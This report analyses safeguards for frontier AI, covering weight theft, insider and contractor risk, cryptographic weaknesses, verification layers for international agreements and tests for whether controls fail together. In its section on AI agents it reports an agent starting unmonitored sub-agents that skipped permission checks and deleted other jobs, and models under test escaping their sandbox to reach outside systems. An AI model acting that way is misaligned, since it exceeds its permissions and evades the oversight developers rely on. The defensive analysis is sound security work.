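No published source gives a probability that someone will steal a leading model's weights, but the ratings give some indication of how the risk varies between attackers. A company near level 3 should stop most criminals, though perhaps not reliably. A leading intelligence service that made the theft a priority would probably succeed more often than not, given enough time. The earlier example used a 40% chance of theft by highly capable attackers, which looks low for such a service and too high for most other attackers.

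Level 3 protection stops criminals more often than it stops spies. It therefore also widens the difference between attackers, and this difference makes safeguards fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

The risk of theft also depends on the number of attempts. RAND's SL4 is meant to withstand institutions that can each carry out more than a hundred such operations a year across all their targets. Suppose five a year target AI developers and each has a 10% chance of success. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If all five depend on the same flaw, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is 10%. Dependence helps the defender here because the attackers need only one success.

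Better access controls may lead to more attempts to steal model weights. Anthropic said in its August report that stealing weights becomes more attractive as developers verify customers more strictly and make distillation harder. An attacker who can no longer get what he needs through false accounts has more reason to break in. Anthropic gave two other reasons to expect the risk to grow: developers are adding computing sites at providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences.

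Model weights are large, so limiting how fast data can leave the network, as Anthropic does, gives the developer some time to notice and stop a theft. A thief who can send out one megabyte a second without attracting attention would need about 23 days to copy two terabytes of weights. He could still copy a password or signing key in a moment. RAND's experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

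The August report listed ten protections, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, a ban on unapproved software and hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. Anthropic blacked out caveats about six of them, so an outsider can't judge how well the ten work together.

### No publicly known theft from a leading closed developer

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a theft of a leading closed model's weights from its developer. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked. Both leaks came from copies the developer had already shared, so neither required breaking into the developer's own network. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online after Meta had distributed them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early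 customer had leaked one of its models.

This silence is only mildly reassuring. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most serious state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that such a theft would have become public by now 20% of the time. The absence of any report should lower the estimate to:

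(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26%

The result depends mostly on the analyst's initial estimate. If thefts usually became public, the silence would mean much more.

### Employees and applicants

The best-documented insider case at an AI company involves plans for computing systems, not weights. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, Ding copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of those chips into one system for training. During the same period, he was working with Chinese technology companies, including one he had founded.

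According to prosecutors, Google noticed in December 2023 that Ding had uploaded files while in China. He said he wanted them as a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted them. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his earlier activity and found the other uploads, which had begun more than a year and a half earlier. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at a Google building to make it seem that he was at work when he was in China.

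Google's file monitoring missed the early uploads, and the colleague defeated the badge system. Two-person approval has a similar weakness, because a thief may need only a colleague who trusts him and doesn't ask many questions, rather than the second thief the rule is meant to require.

The information Ding took could help a rival build the machines to train a Google model, though it would not let anyone run one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) studies a related loss, the theft of techniques that improve AI systems. Some of these techniques can leak in a brief conversation or from a glimpse of a screen, so limits on outgoing data would not stop such leaks. A technique that saves computation could also help a developer stay below a compute threshold or manage with fewer restricted chips.

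The risk of insider theft depends heavily on how many people have access to the weights. Suppose each of them has a one in a thousand chance per year of stealing the weights or helping someone else do so. With a thousand such people, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is 63%. With thirty, it is 3%. Some of RAND's experts insisted on reducing the number to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or impractical. Software that lets people work with a model without being able to copy it would make such a low number more practical.

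The companies now recruit from intelligence agencies to deal with this threat. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises another Financial Times investigation, which found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes a former NSA director. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works.

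These measures don't move a company to a higher RAND level by themselves, but they address a threat that better software can't. Anthropic warned investors that states and competitors could put pressure on its employees. It also said that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so. The same forged documents might get past staff vetting, the access limit and the cloud identity check.

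### Contractors and a setting that switched off two safeguards

Contractors can have powerful access with less supervision. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic found that a few workers at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw in one of its platforms to get a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning of it. The workers did not reach the weights. This may be the same incident that Bloomberg reported that month.

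A larger failure on the same kind of platform disabled two safeguards at once. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic let about 50,000 contract workers who rate its models' answers use the models without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. This removed the usual evidence that the filters were off, and Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months.

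Only the contracting companies had vetted these workers, who exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. It also raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" and acknowledged that it had not considered the rating platforms as a source of risk. A table of safeguards and threats like the earlier one would also have missed the problem, because nobody had thought to add a row for the platforms.

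### AI agents with staff access

Developers increasingly let AI agents do work that requires an employee's permissions. In one incident described in the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring did not cover any of them. One deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how people discovered the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

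Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An AI system can thus be the common cause that defeats several safeguards, without an outside attacker. Weight protection, staff access controls and encryption offer little protection against this, because the developer is already allowed to train and use its own model and often runs it on its own machines.

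Unlike a human insider, a capable agent may be one of thousands of copies of the same model that a company runs, so a fault that makes one copy misuse its access could affect many at once. If another copy reviews its work, the two may share the fault, as the experiments on correlated errors suggest.

### Encryption as a shared foundation

Many of the protections above depend on public-key cryptography, in which the owner of a pair of keys keeps one private and publishes the other. The owner can sign a message with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. Similar methods let two computers set up an encrypted connection. All of this is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. The two most common families of methods are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

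In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used across the internet. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had shared them with the US government. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography (newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers) to protect national security systems. Eight large technology companies urged other organisations to switch as soon as possible.

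Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace the older methods in their own systems several years from now. They now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems done earlier.

They have not published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. After a briefing, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. His advice is a precaution and does not show publicly that anyone can break either kind of cryptography. Outsiders don't know how much computation an attack would take, so they can't tell whether criminals, a few states or nobody could carry one out today.

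The table shows what could happen if an attack became practical. Its entries are inferences from how the controls work, because neither company has disclosed any effect on the controls.

| Control or protection | Where it uses public-key cryptography | What an attacker might be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of the weights | Staff security keys, signed software, encrypted transfers | Pose as an employee, install altered software or read weights in transit |
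| Inference access limit | Encrypted connections, signed login tokens | Use an approved customer's account |
| Cloud identity check | Signatures on electronic passports, customer logins | Present a forged document or take over a verified account |
| Compute threshold | Very little, because the developer counts the computation | Very little, unless he also steals the weights |

One mathematical advance could therefore weaken protections that different companies run with different staff and software. It would also undermine some of the remedies. Checking the signature on a passport's chip is a good defence against forged pictures only while nobody can forge the signature. Confidential computing, which RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported as a next step, also uses signatures to prove that a chip is protecting the data on it.

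A broken cryptographic method would be harder to fix than a stolen key. Microsoft stopped Storm-0558 by blocking one signing key and could issue others. If attackers could calculate private keys from public ones, a new key of the same kind would be no safer than the old one, and they could get it without breaking into anything. If each calculation took a lot of computing power, they would probably concentrate on a few valuable keys, such as those that sign login tokens or software updates.

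Some protections would survive. Companies generally encrypt stored files with cryptography that uses a single secret key, which Prince's warning does not cover, although they often use public-key methods to deliver or protect that key. Limits on outgoing data and monitoring for unusual behaviour would still work to some extent because, like the State Department's alert, they don't depend only on whether a login looks genuine.

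Faisal reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. This is probably a smaller danger to model weights than forged logins are. A thief would have to record terabytes of traffic at the right moment, and open models might have caught up with the stolen one by the time he could decrypt it. The danger lasts longer for customers' identity documents, since a passport can remain valid for ten years.

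The companies' 2027 deadline applies only to their own systems. A developer that meets it will still depend on cloud providers, messaging services and contractors that may not have switched. After the switch, many organisations will also rely on the same few new methods, so a flaw in one would again affect all of them.

The unreleased models that found the weaknesses are now especially valuable to steal. A state that obtained a copy might be able to repeat the discoveries and use them to break into other developers' systems before those developers replaced their encryption.

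## Proposals to make the controls fail separately

Regulators who enforce a compute threshold currently rely on figures from developers. Several researchers have looked for ways to check how a company or a country uses its chips without relying on its own reports. The most detailed proposal is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 interviews with experts. The paper considers rival states, such as the United States and China, that have agreed on rules for large AI projects but don't trust each other to follow them. It describes six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation by itself.

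### Six ways to check the same rule

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip runs only approved system software, which keeps a signed record of its work | Attackers may be able to break the security of existing chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy some of the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work | The strongest version requires new hardware around the chips |
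| Analogue sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors check whether the declared work explains them | Small undeclared uses can hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees regularly meet inspectors in private and can report violations | The few people who know may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
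| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The chip features would give inspectors the clearest view, but hardware flaws are usually impossible to repair after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid this problem because inspectors could add them to existing machines. Storing all the data from a tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the tap would have to record only samples.

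A power meter can't show what a chip computed. Inspectors would therefore rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work on their own chips to check the claimed results. They would then estimate how much computation all the declared work needed and compare that with the sensor readings. A large gap would suggest that the chips had also done undeclared work.

Each layer has to check whether the declared work happened as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres did anything else, and whether there are any hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose whichever violation the inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of other violations but only 40% of hidden data centres, a cheat will build a hidden data centre and succeed 60% of the time, however many layers monitor the known ones.

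### What the six layers share

Baker and colleagues formed the layers by sorting verification methods into groups with similar assumptions, and kept the groups separate "as much as possible". They did not measure how often the layers would fail together. Their published interview questions ask about missing methods and the reliability of each, but not about joint failure. They do, however, discuss much of the overlap:

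- Taps and sensors both need a computing cluster that each side trusts to analyse secret data without leaking it. Inspectors might use the same cluster to examine the chips' own records.
- All three technical layers need hardware and software without hidden flaws, which is hard to guarantee if a rival state controls a supplier.
- Taps and sensors both rely partly on rerunning declared work, so a false declaration that survives this test might get past both.
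- Whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all need someone to reveal a secret. A government can weaken all three by limiting a project to a small, carefully watched team.

OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could shrink such teams, which would weaken all three personnel layers at once.

Chips that block forbidden work would make a hidden data centre useless, but this control depends on inspectors first finding the chip factories and perhaps the older chips, probably with help from informants or satellite images. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) compares physical inspections with chips that report their own location, and similarly finds that both require a secure chip supply chain.

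The same specialists might also test all the technical layers. One person interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, and perhaps a handful of groups that are very good at finding ways to attack hardware. If these groups all tend to miss the same kind of flaw, it could remain in several layers.

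Suppose each of the six layers misses half of all violations. If the layers fail independently, all six miss the same violation 1.6% of the time. If taps and sensors always fail together, and the three personnel layers also fail as a group, there are effectively only three layers and the figure rises to 12.5%. The techniques can fairly be called "largely independent", but it is doubtful that they would fail independently against a state that controls both the suppliers and the staff.

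Some connections between layers help the inspectors. Tampering with chips or sensors requires people, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. The state may have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, whose employees could report it.

Some layers also interfere with each other. Encrypting the data that passes between chips protects a model from thieves, but it also prevents inspectors from reading the data they tap unless they can get the key. Better security at AI companies makes it harder for foreign intelligence agencies to break in and check what the companies are doing.

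The proposal also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. It offers much less protection against someone who runs a stolen model on a single server, because that person needs few accomplices and their power use would fall within the sensors' margin of error. Baker and colleagues think that chip features and taps might still work, for example by keeping the weights encrypted so that only approved chips can use them. At most two of the six layers would therefore work against the capability that most clearly defeats both the compute threshold and the access limit.

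Neither of those two is ready. Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research. They add that access for inspectors can often substitute for technology, since inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

### Separations that companies could adopt

Developers and cloud providers can separate some of their safeguards without waiting for a treaty. Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action addresses the insider threat. Insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*, an article from CISAC, a Stanford research centre.

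The value of a second approver depends on who chooses him. Suppose one employee in a hundred would help a thief. If the company picks the approver at random, the thief has a 1% chance of getting a willing one. If the thief can choose from 20 colleagues and knows which ones would help, the chance is 18%. Choosing at random adds little work, but any two-person rule takes staff time and slows urgent repairs.

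Monitoring by another organisation can catch insiders and large-scale distillers who have already passed the access checks. The outside team needs its own copy of the records as soon as the system creates them, because an insider might alter the originals. However, this arrangement exposes sensitive information about customers and employees to another organisation, and the monitoring software may give attackers a new way into the system, as SolarWinds' software did with its customers' systems.

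Buying from different suppliers is mainly a defence against a capable state that hides a flaw in one company's products. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same calculation on devices from different suppliers, because two unrelated flaws are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer. This roughly doubles the cost of the calculation. Chips from competing designers may still come from the same factory. Ansari notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, and that Samsung and Intel were the only other producers in 2023.

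A developer can also encrypt its stored weights and divide the key between organisations, so that an insider at one of them can't decrypt a copy alone. But the developer may also lose access if a key holder is unavailable. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of obtaining each part of the key, each holder is unavailable 1% of the time, and all these events are independent.

| Parts needed to decrypt | Thief obtains enough parts | Developer is locked out |
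|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 1% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% |

A divided key does not by itself protect a running copy, because the developer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Some researchers want to go further and require several governments to approve certain training before it can proceed. Ansari rates cryptographic control by several parties as speculative, meaning nobody has a clear plan for building it.

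Outside auditors could check the compute figures and security claims that regulators now accept on trust. These checks could help catch a developer that understates its computation or an insider who falsifies its reports. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before the standards are final.

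These commitments are voluntary, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason not to be too critical. If several developers hire the same firm, a mistake in its methods could affect all of them. Auditors also need enough access to check what developers tell them, but an auditor who can copy the weights is another potential insider threat.

Cloud providers could also monitor how customers use their chips to detect those hiding a large training run, including distillers and companies working for a state. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine standard readings from Nvidia chips, such as temperature and power draw, to tell whether a chip was training a model. Their program was right 98.2% of the time overall, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. They used at most eight chips at a time, so the program's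 performance on a large cluster is uncertain.

False alarms are a major drawback. The program wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs that customers say are not training, but 100 of them are. At the overall rates, the program would flag 99 of those 100 and about 300 jobs that are not training, so three in four alarms would be false.

This kind of workload monitoring detects training, so it would not expose a thief who only runs a stolen model. It also needs readings that nobody can fake. A cloud provider can usually protect those readings from its customers, but a regulator monitoring a company that owns its machines would need tamper-resistant features in the chips. In that case, if Baker and colleagues' chip layer failed, the monitoring would fail too.

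### When more guards make a site less safe

Most of these measures add people, companies or equipment. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that such additions can backfire, writing during the rush to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A larger guard force is more likely to include someone who works for the enemy. Guards who know that others are watching may also become less careful, and people who feel better protected may take greater risks.

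Sagan compared the insider problem to adding engines to an aircraft, which makes it less likely that all the engines will stop but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. For AI controls, an extra contractor with access to the weights adds a similar risk. A cloud provider might also check a customer less carefully because the developer has already approved them, and a developer might release a more dangerous model because it has more safeguards.

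Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, agreed that these effects exist but questioned their strength. His *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) used Sagan's example of shirking, in which one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn then changed the assumption, and the table shows the resulting effectiveness of the whole force.

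| Effect of each additional guard on every guard's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 guards | 4 guards | 6 guards | 10 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 15 percentage points | 75% | 84% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Falls by 15% of its current value | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| Falls by 5% of its current value | 75% | 92% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Starts at 10% and rises by a fifth | 10% | 23% | 53% | 82% | over 99% |

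The last row reflects Bunn's point that guards may fight better in a larger force. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. Neither Bunn nor Sagan had data to show which row was closest to reality. In a talk transcribed by CISAC (2017), Sagan recalled that the exchange made them both realise how little good empirical work there was on insiders.

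A later simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three concerns. When managers hired more guards without increasing their capacity to supervise them, security improved for a while and then declined. Shirking made the insider problem worse. Greater risk-taking did not reverse the gains, but it left the site more vulnerable to an insider. Because Ghaffarzadegan built the simulation on Sagan's assumptions, it shows how these effects could interact but not how strong they are.

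Bunn also argued that a larger guard force copes better with a traitor. If three attackers have one accomplice among five guards, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one accomplice among twenty guards makes little difference. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

This reply is less convincing for AI models. Nineteen loyal guards can outfight a traitor, but once an employee has copied a model's weights, loyal colleagues can't recover them. Sagan's warning therefore applies most strongly to measures that give more people access to the weights. Adding people who approve requests or watch the logs is less risky, provided they can't copy the model.

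### One strong barrier or several weaker ones

If a capable state can beat every layer, a defender may do better to spend its budget on one strong control at a chokepoint the state has to pass. Suppose the same budget would buy either one control that stops the state 70% of the time or four that each stop it 20% of the time. The state gets past the single control 30% of the time. It gets past all four weaker controls 41% of the time if they fail independently, and 80% of the time if they always fail together. The single control is better in both cases, but by much more when the weaker ones share a flaw.

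The weights are one obvious chokepoint, since a stolen copy bypasses two controls. Advanced chips are another, because few companies make them. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an international agreement may not be necessary, at least in the short term, if the United States keeps its lead through strong chip export controls and very strong protection of the weights.

Both chokepoints have gaps. Protecting the weights does not prevent distillation, and restricting chips does little against someone who needs only one server. A chokepoint built into chips would also need meters that count a chip's computation, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and four more years to deploy enough of them. By then, chip production may have spread to more countries. In one design, a single sealed processor would do all the monitoring on a chip. This would be easier to protect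 than thousands of small circuits, but an attacker who defeated it would disable the whole mechanism.

Concentrating the budget on one control also makes sense only if more money keeps making that control stronger. Early improvements, such as giving staff hardware security keys, are often cheap, but the last ones may be extremely expensive or impossible. A developer that can't yet stop a leading intelligence service at any price may benefit more from spending its next million dollars on other controls.

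Weaker layers can be useful even if a capable attacker beats all of them. Bunn says a security system has to detect attackers, delay them and defeat them, because even the best guards are useless if they arrive too late. Suppose each layer takes an intruder a week to get through, with a 30% chance that someone notices him by the end of that week, and that the defenders need two weeks after noticing him to lock him out.

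| Layers | Chance of locking him out in time |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 30% |
| 4 | 51% |
| 5 | 66% |

None of these layers would stop the intruder alone, but together they give the defenders time to act. The calculation assumes that the chances of noticing him are independent from week to week. If a single false log hides him from every layer, extra layers do not make detection more likely.

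Layers can also make an attack more expensive. Ansari argues that chip safeguards can be breakable as long as they cost companies and criminal groups more to defeat than to obey, and leave evidence if a state tampers with them. Suppose altering one chip costs $10,000. A state that wants to train a model secretly on ten thousand chips would have to spend $100 million, and inspectors could find evidence on any of those chips. But someone running a stolen model on eight chips would spend only $80,000.

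The best use of layers therefore depends on how long the attack takes. A secret training run lasts weeks or months, so several imperfect checks have a good chance of exposing it in time to act. Copying the weights may take much less time and can't be undone. Developers have a stronger reason to concentrate spending on defenses against copying, and to choose additional layers mainly for how well they slow it and raise an alarm.

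### How to test for independence

An assessor can begin with a dependency map, which lists everything each control needs, including staff, suppliers, software, records, keys and legal powers. Anything that appears under two controls is a possible common cause of failure. If two controls use different suppliers, the assessor should also check whether those suppliers get their data from the same source.

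Maps take little effort to make but include only the connections somebody thinks of, so they could miss one like the shared cable route at Browns Ferry. The assessor also has to update the map when a company changes supplier or merges two systems, because Microsoft's separate sign-in systems became connected through such a change.

Exercises can reveal some overlooked connections between controls. American nuclear plants must undergo mock attacks in which both sides carry harmless weapons similar to those in laser tag. Bunn says these tests have been enormously valuable in exposing weaknesses, even though the guards know when a test is happening. For AI controls, organisers could give a test team one capability, such as an employee's account, a convincing front company or a copy of a harmless substitute for the real model. They could then count how many controls the team defeats with that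 capability alone.

Such exercises also produce enough failures to analyse, which real attacks on these controls may not. Suppose each of two controls fails in 20% of exercises. If they are independent, both should fail in 4%, or about two of 50 exercises. If both fail in six of the 50, the assessor should suspect a shared cause, because independent controls would produce six or more joint failures only about 1.4% of the time.

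The test teams should vary in ability. If they are all equally capable, two controls may appear independent even though the strongest real attackers would beat both, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Bunn also recommends that people outside the guard force design the exercises, since guards are unlikely to look seriously for evidence of their own shirking. The same is probably true of employees who run a company's access checks.

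Shared incident reports would add evidence from real attackers. Developers and cloud providers could record what caused each failure and what connected the affected controls, as analysts do for nuclear plants. They would also need to report attacks that got past one control before another stopped them, since the public record mostly omits these. Sharing reports could also expose a customer who splits a large training run between several cloud providers. Ansari says this practice is difficult to detect if the providers don't exchange information.

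Companies may be reluctant to tell competitors about their failures. A database of weaknesses at every major developer would also attract attackers. It could leave out identifying details, as the nuclear database does, and withhold technical details until every affected company has fixed the flaw.
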